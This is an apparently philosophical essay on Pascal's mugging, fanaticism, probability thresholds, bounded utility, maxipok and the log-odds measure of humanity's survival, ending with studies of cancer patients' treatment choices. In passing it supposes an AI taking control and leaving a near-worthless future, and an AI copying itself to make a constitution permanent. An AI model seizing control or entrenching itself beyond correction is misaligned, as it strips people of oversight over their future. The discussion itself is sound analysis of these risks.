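When the mugger made an earlier offer to bring back 2,000 times the money the next day, Pascal gave a good answer: a stranger was much less likely to bring 20,000 livres than 100. Larger promises don't help the mugger if the probability that he will keep them falls at least as fast as the promises grow. The mugger gets round this by claiming powers that would make every promise equally easy to keep, and Pascal doesn't object.

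The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to restore Pascal's answer. Very few people can each decide the fate of N others when N is large, so the probability that you are one of them should shrink roughly in proportion as N grows. The expected number of lives at stake then stops growing with N. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could make people dismiss such a claim even when they had enough evidence to take it seriously.

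Another answer is that refusing might be just as likely to produce the reward, since some other magician may favour people who keep their wallets. This works only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. If Pascal gives the second magician nine tenths of the probability he gives the mugger, paying still gains him ten expected days in exchange for one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought the chances were unequal because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

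### The case for paying

Most people conclude that expected value gives the wrong answer here. Some philosophers defend that answer, or at least a general principle behind it that they call fanaticism. According to this principle, for any probability above zero and any modest good, there is some good so great that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

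*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) compares two ways to spend $2,000. One would certainly save a person from malaria. The other would fund research into running blissful minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the research would be a terrible use of the money, but he doesn't trust that intuition. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one without any risk. These are real mistakes about fairly small probabilities, but someone who corrected them all could still refuse a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

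His first positive argument comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems clearly better than saving one life for certain. It seems better still to multiply the number of lives again, by as much as you like, and lower the chance by another one part in a million. After about 69 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below 10⁻³⁰. If every step was an improvement, and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

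Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later developed this into a paradox about tiny probabilities and enormous values. All three ways to respond are uncomfortable. We can accept the last gamble. We can say that somewhere along the chain, no increase in the number of lives, however vast, makes up for losing a millionth of the chance. Or we can give up transitivity, which leaves us open to the money pump. Most opponents of fanaticism choose the second response, and there are two main ways to do so.

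### Ignoring small chances

The simplest response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton points out that we live only once. Maximising expected value is a good policy over a long enough series of gambles, but a human life is far too short for gambles like the mugger's. Someone who accepted an independent offer with the same odds as Pascal's every second for eighty years would have about one chance in four million of ever winning.

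Wilkinson replies that Monton's argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and across all of them even very unlikely bets will sometimes succeed. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that nearly everyone, apart from the most risk-averse, would want us to choose the highest expected value consistently over a longer series of decisions.

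Neither reply helps much against the mugger. The average result of many gambles becomes predictable only if the gambles are independent, and gambles on muggers who claim magic powers are not. If there is no magic, all the muggers are lying, and everyone who pays loses their money.

A threshold causes problems even for someone who accepts Monton's reasoning. Suppose a person ignores every chance below one in a million. The risk of dying on a single car journey might be one in ten million, so they never wear a seat belt, although over 40,000 journeys the risk adds up to 0.4%. If ten million people enter a draw in which one of them will certainly be cured of a disease, each person's chance of winning is below the threshold, so the draw looks worthless unless the entrants are considered together. The person would also choose a chance of saving one life that is just above the threshold over a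 slightly smaller chance, just below it, of saving everybody.

Petra Kosonen has studied how a trader could exploit such a person. Suppose a charity has a 1% chance of getting permission for a medical trial, and the trial would have a one in 100,000 chance of curing a terrible disease. Today the chance of a cure is one in ten million, which the person ignores. But they know that if permission comes, the chance will be one in 100,000, which they won't ignore, and they will give $1,000. Today they see that as a 1% risk of wasting $1,000, so they would pay up to $10 for a contract that forbids the gift. Once permission came, they would pay again to cancel the contract.

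The philosopher Nick Smith argues that because nobody can calculate with perfect precision, any reasonable rule must let people treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold itself, so people could ignore chances twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually chances of any size.

### Putting a ceiling on value

The second way to avoid fanaticism is to keep expected utility but give utility an upper limit. Each additional life then adds less utility than the one before, and the total never passes the ceiling. For instance, let the utility of n good lives be

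U(n) = n / (n + 10 billion).

This utility function rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life has a utility of about one ten-billionth, so a gamble with less than about that chance of success can't be better than saving one life for certain, whatever the prize. A person with this utility function would refuse the mugger without breaking any of the coherence axioms.

But they would rank small and large versions of the same choice differently. They would prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but would prefer saving 100 billion for certain to a 90% chance of saving 200 billion. Wilkinson finds this absurd. It makes sense for a person's hundredth apple to be worth less to them than the first, but a stranger's life doesn't become less valuable because many other people are alive.

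He thinks a further objection is worse. If U measures everything good that ever happens, it has to include the past. Let B be the number of good lives that nobody's choice can now affect. With a little algebra, the smallest chance of an unlimited good worth taking in place of one certain life comes out as

1 / (B + 10 billion + 1).

This is about one in 10 billion if B is zero, and about one in 110 billion if 100 billion people have already lived good lives. A gamble with one chance in 50 billion is therefore too unlikely in the first case but worth taking in the second. A donor choosing between malaria nets and a long shot would need to know how many people had lived well in ancient Egypt. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. The donor could avoid it by counting only the lives affected by the present choice, but then saving ten billion people one at a time would be worth twice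 as much as saving them all together.

Wilkinson criticises people who reject fanaticism for failing to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2023) objects that the general principle behind this criticism is itself inconsistent with fanaticism. The St Petersburg game shows the difficulty. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. A ticket for the game gives its holder two happy days if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds one day to the ticket's expected value, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite.

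Suppose you hold a ticket but haven't looked at the result. If you maximise expected value, you already know that, whatever finite number of days it shows, you will want to give up a day to swap it for a fresh ticket. Yet before you look, a fresh ticket minus one day is plainly worse than the ticket you have.

Fanatics could restrict the principle to gambles with a finite number of possible results and keep using it against their opponents. This restriction has some justification, because infinities cause difficulties for nearly every theory, but it means both sides now have to make exceptions. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that the premises of the Egyptology argument also survive Russell's objections.

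### Long shots that are optional

Tarsney offers a position between these. He considers a choice irrational only if it is stochastically dominated, meaning that another option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. On its own, this rule seems far too weak, since it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving a thousand.

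The rule that you must choose an option if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of total good becomes stronger once you account for how little you know about the rest of the world. Suppose what matters is the total amount of good in the universe, and you are unsure of that total to within about a billion lives. Saving one person raises the total to a given level only if it would otherwise fall just short, which has about a one in a billion chance of being the case. A long shot at an astronomically large good takes the total past almost any level if it succeeds. So if its chance of success is well over one in a billion, it gives the better chance at every level, and the rule requires you to choose it. If its chance is much smaller, saving one person is more likely to reach some of the levels, and the rule permits either choice.

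Tarsney works out how closely stochastic dominance follows expected value in ordinary cases. An option with a 50% chance of costing one life and some chance of saving two has a positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%. If the person's uncertainty about everything else covers a range of only about a thousand lives, the option stochastically dominates doing nothing once that chance passes about 25.2%. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives, expected value favours the gamble above 0.025%, but stochastic dominance requires taking it only above about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

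Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives. A one-in-10³⁰ chance of securing them is worth 10²² lives in expectation, more than anyone could save from malaria. Tarsney's rule allows a person to decline that chance, but it requires anyone who cares about the total amount of good to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving that future rather than save one life for certain.

This is the most useful of these positions for people whose cause is unlikely to succeed, because it separates a million-to-one project from the mugger's offer without an arbitrary threshold. But it also implies that being more ignorant about distant galaxies obliges a person to accept longer odds here on Earth, which is close to the problem raised in the Egyptology objection. Tarsney accepts this implication. Below the threshold, his rule permits either choice, so a person offered one chance in 10³⁰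 may pay or refuse.

### The chance of making a difference

Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. In the sequel dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger hands Pascal's descendant a pile of research on existential risk. A common reply is that the probability of disaster is not tiny. Price (2023) makes this reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

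Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks the critics and their opponents are both wrong. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You tell him this is a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. But that is no reason to pay, because what matters is the chance that giving him your wallet prevents hell, and that chance is minute.

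Whether Price's reply works therefore depends on who is making the decision. He was criticising the journal *Nature* for dismissing the danger, and he was writing about how institutions handle risk. If governments acting together could halve a 10% risk, they would have a 5% chance of making the difference, and nobody would call that a mugging. A single donor can't use that 5% as the chance that their own donation makes the difference.

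Thornley believes an individual's chance is high enough anyway. The situation is still unsettled, and he reckons his readers are at most about four steps of acquaintance from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four people has a 5% chance of persuading the next, and that the message has a 1% chance of averting disaster if it reaches the top. The overall chance is then one in 16 million, which amounts to an expected 500 lives saved out of today's eight billion. If each person has only a 1% chance of persuading the next, the overall chance is one in ten billion, or an expected 0.8 of a life. Both chances are far higher than the one Pascal gave his mugger, but the second is below the one in a billion that Tarsney's rule roughly requires. One reader asked Thornley for his own estimate, and how high it would have to be to justify a whole career rather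 than just small precautions like wearing a seat belt.

*Pascal's mugging*, an entry in an online reference work, compares such efforts to voting, where people accept a tiny chance of deciding the result. A commenter on Thornley's post thought the analogy poor, because voters also keep democracy going and can do some good without being decisive. Another added that even losing votes change the totals, which politicians take into account. A researcher whose project fails may likewise train a colleague or rule out a mistake. This is a reason to count indirect effects when estimating the chance of making a difference, though counting them makes the estimate harder.

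The most important reply was that a person who might avert the disaster might also cause it. The commenter noted that most people in AI safety think some of their colleagues' respected projects are making things worse, and that they disagree about which. In the alley, the stranger either helps or does nothing. Thornley agreed that both chances count, so the value of acting is

value at stake × (chance of averting disaster − chance of causing it).

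With three chances in ten million of averting the disaster and two of causing it, the net benefit is one chance in ten million, or an expected 800 lives. Ignoring probabilities below 2.5 in ten million would be dangerous here, because it would remove the harm from the calculation and leave the benefit in.

Yudkowsky has also said that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny chances of huge effects. One reason he gave was that some projects had at least a moderate chance of helping, so money would be better spent on those than on any tiny chance. His later forecast makes it harder to maintain that such projects exist.

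### When the danger never stops

The arguments so far assume that averting a disaster secures an immense future. David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*. As Riley Harris explains in a summary, Thorstad starts from a simple model in which every century is equally valuable, the risk of extinction is the same in each, and people today can change the risk only in their own century.

Let v be the value of a century that humanity survives, and r the risk in each. The expected value of the future is

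v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

If humanity gets through the present century, that century and everything after it are worth v/r. Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk. They raise the chance of surviving it by f × r, so they gain

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whatever the risk was, and removing it completely is worth one century.

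| | Risk halved from 20% to 10% | Risk halved from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of surviving this century | 10 points | 1 point |
| Centuries expected if humanity survives this one | 5 | 50 |
| Gain in centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A century of human life is still an enormous good, but it doesn't outweigh everything else. If the risk of extinction stays constant, the astronomical numbers no longer apply, because humanity will almost certainly not last long enough to reach them. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about two in 10⁴⁴.

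Even if each century is better than the last, people who think the danger is high and will stay high have less reason to work on it than people who think it is low. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain from reducing this century's risk is f × v/r, where f is the fraction of the risk removed, v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. Halving a 20% risk is then worth 2.5 times the present century, and halving a 2% risk is worth 25 times. This result is awkward for anyone who argues that survival matters most because it is so unlikely.

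They can escape it by arguing that the danger is temporary, a hypothesis called the time of perils. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth 1,000. Thorstad considers three arguments for the hypothesis and finds none convincing. Humanity's wisdom may catch up with its power, but nobody has stated this argument precisely enough to support a risk as low as 0.01%. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but spending may fail to control new technology, which seems to be the source of the most worrying risks. Settlements on other planets would protect people from some disasters, though probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

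One reader was disappointed that Thorstad says almost nothing about advanced AI here, since most people who believe in the time of perils believe in it because of AI. Another thought it reasonable to leave so large a dispute to a separate paper. The omission matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's readers. The simple model describes their situation if they expect to survive one dangerous technology only to meet the next, but not if an AI that does what people want would also protect them from later dangers.

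In the simple model, an optimist about survival could treat every bit of log-odds as equally valuable without going far wrong. If s is the chance of surviving this century, one bit raises that chance by s(1−s)/(1+s), and multiplying by the value of surviving gives s/(1+s) centuries. A bit is therefore worth 0.495 centuries when survival is 98% likely and 0.444 when it is 80% likely. But at 1% a bit is worth only about 0.01 centuries, and below that its value roughly halves each time the chance of survival halves.

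### The price of a bit in other goods

An agent that pays a fixed price for each bit of log-odds ignores the size of the prize, so a mugger can't get more money from it by promising a larger one. But the agent pays as much to raise the chance of success from 10⁻³⁰ to 2 × 10⁻³⁰ as from 33% to 50%, whether success means saving humanity or finding a lost umbrella.

To see how far this is from expected value, suppose that success means saving the eight billion people alive today, and that money could otherwise save a life for $2,000, as in Wilkinson's example.

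| Chance before | Chance after one bit | Lives saved in expectation | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 50% | 1.3 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| 1% | 1.98% | 78 million | $157 billion |
| One in a million | Two in a million | 8,000 | $16 million |
| One in a trillion | Two in a trillion | 0.008 | $16 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | Far less than a cent |

A fixed price of $16 million is right only in the third row. An agent that kept to it would refuse to pay $17 million to raise humanity's chance of survival from a third to a half. A mugger could also exploit the agent by repeatedly offering to double a chance of 10⁻³⁰, without having to promise it 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Even if every doubling was real, after sixty of them the agent would have spent $960 million, enough to save 480,000 people from malaria, and the chance of success would be only about one in a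 trillion.

If the price per bit rises with the stakes, the agent no longer values humanity the same as an umbrella, but it still pays as much for a bit at a probability of 10⁻³⁰ as at 33%. Counting bits would not help Pascal either, because it makes the mugger's offer look substantial. If he thought he had one chance in 10¹⁷ of the happy days without paying, the offer would raise that to one in 10¹⁶, a gain of 3.3 bits. An agent that thought success impossible would have to pay any price for the slightest chance of it, because going from zero to any positive probability gains infinitely many bits.

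A sensible way to value a bit is to multiply the probability it adds by the value of success. Someone who does this is maximising expected value again, and if the prize is large enough, they still have to choose between paying the mugger, setting a threshold or a ceiling, and treating such offers as optional. They also need to estimate how good success would be, because if survival would be only half as good as they had hoped, every bit is worth half as much.

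## Survival in a poor future: outcomes that are not simply good or bad

Humanity might survive under a permanent dictatorship, or go on inflicting misery on animals for as long as it exists. If success and failure are the only possible outcomes, log-odds, probability and expected value rank plans in the same order. But if some surviving futures are better than others, these measures can disagree even about a single choice.

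### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Under this rule, a future can therefore be a failure even if humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives two examples. The world might enter a totalitarian regime and never escape, or an AI might take control and make the future almost worthless while keeping some humans alive.

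Bostrom's main reason is that the future could be so large that even a small cut in the risk of losing it is worth more in expectation than almost anything else. He offers maxipok as a rule of thumb so that people don't have to value every possible future. He grants that it works best when likely futures are nearly all either very good or very bad. He suggests they might be, because humanity either goes extinct or survives, and many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best path.

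One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 post asked whether the log-odds objective would ever recommend anything different from maxipok, and another took it to be maxipok plus warnings against wishful plans. Those warnings don't change the goal. Yudkowsky also seems to have shared Bostrom's picture of the future. In a 2013 discussion with Beckstead, he called the future a pass-fail test of whether people build a self-improving AI with the right goals before something makes that impossible. If he is right, an objective that counts only the odds of passing leaves out little that matters.

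### Three plans on one scale

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1. Humanity has a 1% chance of surviving, and if it survives, its future will be worth 0.2. It can follow one of three plans.

| | Chance of survival | Value of that future | Added chance of an outcome worth −1 | Gain in log-odds (bits) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
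| Plan A | 2% | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| Plan B | 1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Plan C | 3% | 0.2 | 2% | 1.6 | −0.014 |

Someone who maximises the log-odds of survival chooses C, ranks A second and sees no benefit in B, while someone who maximises expected value chooses B and ranks C last. An outcome worth −1, such as an immense population in lasting agony, is as bad as the best future is good. On this scale, C is worse than certain extinction. C would match B only if the chance of the terrible outcome fell from 2% to 0.1%.

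The table doesn't count the terrible outcome as survival. If the people suffering in it count as survivors, C's chance of survival is 5% and its gain is 2.4 bits, so the risk of the terrible outcome makes C look better.

A beats B if B improves the future only to 0.3, and they tie at 0.4, because doubling the chance of survival is exactly as good as doubling the value of what survives. That gives an exchange rate between bits and quality. One bit raises a chance of survival S to 2S/(1+S), so it is worth as much as improving the surviving future by a fraction

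(1−S) / (1+S).

| Chance of survival | Improvement in the future that is worth one bit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

### The case for better futures

Most people who argue for working on the quality of the future think survival is likely. In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because the future could still fall far short of what is possible. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) multiplies "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, and concludes that the two are comparable priorities. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill said that his example used a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and that his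 own estimate was a little lower.

With an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 0.2, the expected value is 0.16. Removing all the risk would raise it to 0.2, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. If the chance of survival is instead 1%, the expected value is 0.002. Certain survival would raise that to 0.2, but a perfect future would raise it only to 0.01. So there is far more room to improve quality if MacAskill is right about the risk, and far more room to improve survival if Yudkowsky is. Neither comparison shows which improvement is easier to make. A pessimist offered plans A and B should still take B.

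*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which maxipok does harm. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. The article divides a plan's gain in expected value into two parts:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

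Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the plan. If K₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 to expected value through greater safety and subtracts 0.05 by making the future poorer, a net loss of 0.04. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of catastrophe counts. Using log-odds makes this mistake look even more attractive, since certain survival is infinitely many bits better than a 99% chance of survival.

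But the example works only if the risk of extinction without the government is low. If that risk were above 5%, the government would be worth having, and at 99% it would raise the expected value from 0.01 to 0.95. A pessimist who follows maxipok is therefore less likely to make this mistake.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that maxipok would be sound if likely futures fell into two tight clusters, one nearly worthless and one very good, and nobody could bring about an outcome outside those clusters. It calls this assumption Dichotomy.

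Bostrom's hope that good civilisations converge on the best path is one way to support it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Great wealth might help, since people who have satisfied their selfish wants may spend the rest on moral aims. But they could still be wrong about morality and spend it on, for example, filling the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

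Another defence of maxipok is that a very good future is easy to reach. A hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on an unspoiled Earth may already seem close to the best that anyone could want. If value has a ceiling near that point, most surviving futures might come close to it. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, because ten times as many people in torment seems far worse. The article puts the number of star systems that humanity could reach at about 10²². If one happy solar system is near the ceiling, then even a chance of about one in 10²² that somebody uses all those systems to create suffering would make survival bad in expectation. A low ceiling on value can therefore hardly be used to defend maxipok.

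Alternatively, the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly every other likely use, so that anything less is close to worthless. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests pleasure may not have such extreme peaks either. The article leaves the question open but points out that different groups may divide up space. If half the resources go to the best use and half to something nearly worthless, the future is worth about 0.5.

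One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the article, drew the opposite conclusion from dividing up space. The reader argued that good and bad societies would average out across vast numbers of separate groups, so the total would be hard to influence except by surviving until the division. This argument works if the groups develop independently, but not if they all inherit the same fault, such as laws that give digital minds no protection.

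Maxipok's critics also have to show that smaller improvements last. In 2013 Beckstead argued for improving the world's long-term course in ways other than preventing catastrophe. One critic replied that later, wiser people could repair any fault except extinction or something close to it, and asked what predictable influence Peter Abelard, a leading twelfth-century theologian, had had on modern values. Beckstead's examples of lasting faults were more modest, such as a constitution that favours some classes of people and requires too large a majority to amend.

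*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that advanced AI could make such faults permanent. An AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store the original in many places, and check later copies against it. According to the article, such an irreversible settlement is at least as likely this century as extinction. A reader doubted that the settlement would last, since an AI that keeps learning may come to understand its own goals differently.

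### In defence of maxipok

Another reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb can't be false. It should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other rules people might realistically follow, and one bad result in an imagined case is little evidence of that. The reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, according to which most ways of getting permanently stuck short of the best futures leave a world less than a tenth as good as those futures. Such outcomes would already be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover most of what its critics want to prevent.

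Bostrom had made a related complaint to Beckstead that a philosopher can keep weakening a principle until it becomes "do what is best", which is correct but unhelpful. The Forethought article lists things to work on, including the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space, but the reader complained that it doesn't show that people who pursued them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

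A third, practical defence is that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a good reason to build treaties around survival, but a weaker reason to ignore their other effects on the future.

### Whether survival is good at all

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the future is worth having on average. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) surveys the reasons for and against that assumption, asking how well things can be expected to go for humans, animals and any other minds that matter morally if humanity survives to a given date. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen points out that this is far from saying they will. David Benatar thinks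 it would be better if there were no more people. Todd May argues that humans torment animals so much, and are so unlikely to stop, that the case that extinction would be desirable deserves serious thought.

Mogensen also shows that the meaning of survival depends on why someone values it. People who want to preserve humanity as it is may not count descendants with radically alien minds as survival. Others care most about which values govern the future, and would accept very strange descendants provided they changed for good reasons. Owen Cotton-Barratt went further in a *Discussion Thread* (2025), writing that work on AI risk is almost all about improving futures in which "we" survive, because intelligence from Earth would continue as AI even if every human died. On his account, work that most people regard as improving the chance of survival really improves the quality of the future.

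The length of survival matters too. Mogensen compares extinction to the death of a young woman who steps in front of a bus. If we compare her death with a case in which the same crash injures her and she dies a few weeks later, she has lost only those weeks. Similarly, a plan that prevents extinction this year may only postpone it, and a single figure for the chance of survival doesn't show how long survival would last.

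Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* considers a gamble in which humanity's survival brings a 99% chance of an enormous flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally enormous dystopia, where most people wish they didn't exist. Many people think that creating a happy life is neutral and creating a miserable one is bad. If so, they should hope for extinction, because only the miserable lives would count. The speaker who holds this view in Karnofsky's dialogue is appalled by the conclusion. Anyone who prefers the gamble to extinction must think the flourishing civilisation is at least 1/99 as good as the dystopia is bad. The threshold is much higher for Plan C, which has a 3% chance of an ordinary future and a 2% chance of an outcome worth −1. Plan C is better than extinction only if the ordinary future is worth more than two thirds as much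 as the best one.

One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would hold vast numbers of lives worse than death, because people able to end such lives would do so. The reader made an exception for suffering that somebody creates as a threat. But the inhabitants of Karnofsky's dystopia don't have that choice, and neither do animals.

Karnofsky is torn about how much extra lives count. He still favours work on AI risk because he thinks the danger is very large and neglected, which would be reason enough even if estimates of how many people it affects were much lower.

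### Redefining success

An obvious fix is to maximise the log-odds of "survival with a flourishing civilisation" rather than bare survival. That requires drawing a line between futures in which civilisation flourishes and those in which it doesn't.

| Lowest value that counts as success | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
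| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the line at 0.4, the new objective recommends B, as expected value does. But A, C and doing nothing tie at minus infinity, although A is a modest improvement and C risks a catastrophe worse than extinction. With the line at 0.6, all four options tie. Maxipok has the same difficulty, because its advice on A and B depends on whether a future stuck at 0.2 counts as a "drastic" loss.

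Differences among successes are also lost when outcomes are sorted only into success and failure. If a future worth more than 0.4 counts as a success, a 1.5% chance of a future worth 0.5 scores 0.6 bits higher in log-odds than a 1% chance of the best possible future, which is worth 1. Expected value favours the 1% chance, at 0.01 against 0.0075.

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, plausibly with little existential risk and room for many moral views. He chose a target that doesn't require anyone to describe the ideal future, partly because earlier attempts to build utopias did great harm. Reaching viatopia may be a better definition of success than any list of utopian features. People would still need to know how good the future is likely to be if society reaches viatopia, and how bad it would be if it doesn't.

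The log-odds objective can be made to agree fully with expected value, using the method that values a holiday in Bangkok by an equivalent gamble. Let the best outcome be worth 1 and the worst −1. Extinction, worth 0, is then as good as an even chance of either. Any plan with expected value E is as good as a gamble with a chance of (E+1)/2 of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. That chance is 50.1% for doing nothing, 50.2% for A, 50.25% for B and 49.3% for C. Its log-odds put B first, then A, doing nothing and C, the same order as expected value.

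But the bits no longer mean what Yudkowsky intended. A humanity that is 99% likely to go extinct is now on the steepest part of the logistic curve, and plan A, which added a whole bit to the log-odds of survival, now adds about 0.006 of a bit. The figure would change again if the worst outcome were worse than −1. Calculating any of this requires first valuing every outcome and working out the expected values, which are enough to choose B without the logarithms.

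## Terminal illness and hopeless resistance: dignity as a good in itself

A patient with advanced cancer can ask doctors not to restart their heart if it stops. Many people would call this choice dignified, though it lowers the patient's chance of survival. Suppose resuscitation would work 2% of the time, which is log-odds of −5.6 bits. Without it, a patient whose heart has stopped will die, so the log-odds fall to minus infinity. If Yudkowsky's definition applied to a single person, refusing resuscitation would be one of the least dignified choices possible.

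In a discussion of what LessWrong users mean by "dignity", one reader said that patients refuse resuscitation because they want to die on their own terms, without leaving behind a mangled body and medical debts. The reader added that someone else might travel to a country with legal euthanasia and have their body frozen while it is still in good condition, hoping that future doctors can revive it. The reader thought this would maximise the odds of survival and be dignified for that person, but that it reflected unusual values.

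Another participant replied that Yudkowsky's essay also uses "dignity" in its ordinary sense of acting in a way worthy of respect. The participant granted that there can be dignity in choosing to die while well, but said Yudkowsky claims that a civilisation acts with dignity when it does what it can to survive. On this reading, log-odds measure how well humanity is doing at what would earn it respect, and the word keeps its ordinary meaning.

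That fits most of the essay, including the remark about humanity's tombstone. But the two senses of dignity differ when admirable conduct doesn't improve the chance of survival. Someone in the same discussion compared the essay to a passage in a Harry Potter novel that contrasts being dragged into an arena to fight to the death with walking in with one's head held high. If both fighters have the same chance of living, they score the same in Yudkowsky's unit. He does think it undignified to run through the streets wailing of doom, but when his imagined questioner asks why, he answers that it makes people associate belief in the danger with those who can't control their emotions, which would hurt humanity's position if an unexpected hope appeared.

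Patients who refuse resuscitation also decide mainly for themselves. Nobody can make the same choice for humanity, because most of the people it would affect want to live.

### How patients choose

Doctors have studied how seriously ill people weigh survival against comfort, and whether hope changes the decision. *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences* (Weeks, Cook and colleagues, 1998) compared how patients with metastatic lung or colon cancer and their doctors estimated the patients' chances of living six months. The doctors were quite accurate, but the patients were too hopeful. According to CancerNetwork, 82% of the patients overestimated their survival.

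The hopeful patients were more likely to want treatment aimed at extending life, and the link was strongest where patient and doctor disagreed most. Among patients whose doctors gave them a 10% chance or less, those who put their own chance above 90% had 8.5 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment. These patients differed from their doctors by at least 6.3 bits of log-odds. The 8.5 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 24.

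Weeks and colleagues also found that patients who wanted life-extending treatment were more likely to undergo aggressive treatment but, after allowing for other known influences on survival, were no more likely to be alive at six months. An accompanying editorial said that "far too many patients are fighting a battle they cannot win" and that they were missing good care at the end of life.

Few of these patients may have known that they were disagreeing with anyone. In a later study reported by Medical Xpress (2016), 236 patients and their oncologists estimated the patient's chance of living two years. The estimates differed in 68% of cases, and the patient was nearly always the more hopeful. Only one in ten of those patients, about 16 people, knew that their doctor disagreed. The rest can't have been defying their doctor's forecast, because they didn't know it differed from their own.

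None of this shows that hope leads people to choose useless treatment, because patients who badly want treatment may persuade themselves that their prospects are good. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability* reports a similar link in people with previously treated lung cancer. After adjustment for age, education, depression and other factors, patients who understood their prognosis had 0.39 times the odds of preferring life-prolonging treatment compared with those who didn't. Before adjustment the ratio was 0.63, and its confidence interval included 1, meaning no difference.

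A randomised trial gives better evidence, though on a different question. Between 2006 and 2009, Jennifer Temel and colleagues recruited 151 people with newly diagnosed metastatic lung cancer at a single institution. All could have the usual cancer treatment. *Palliative Radiotherapy with or without Additional Care* reports that one group also saw a palliative care specialist within three weeks and at least monthly after that. Palliative care treats pain, other symptoms and distress instead of the disease. Patients in the other group saw a specialist only if they, their family or their oncologist asked.

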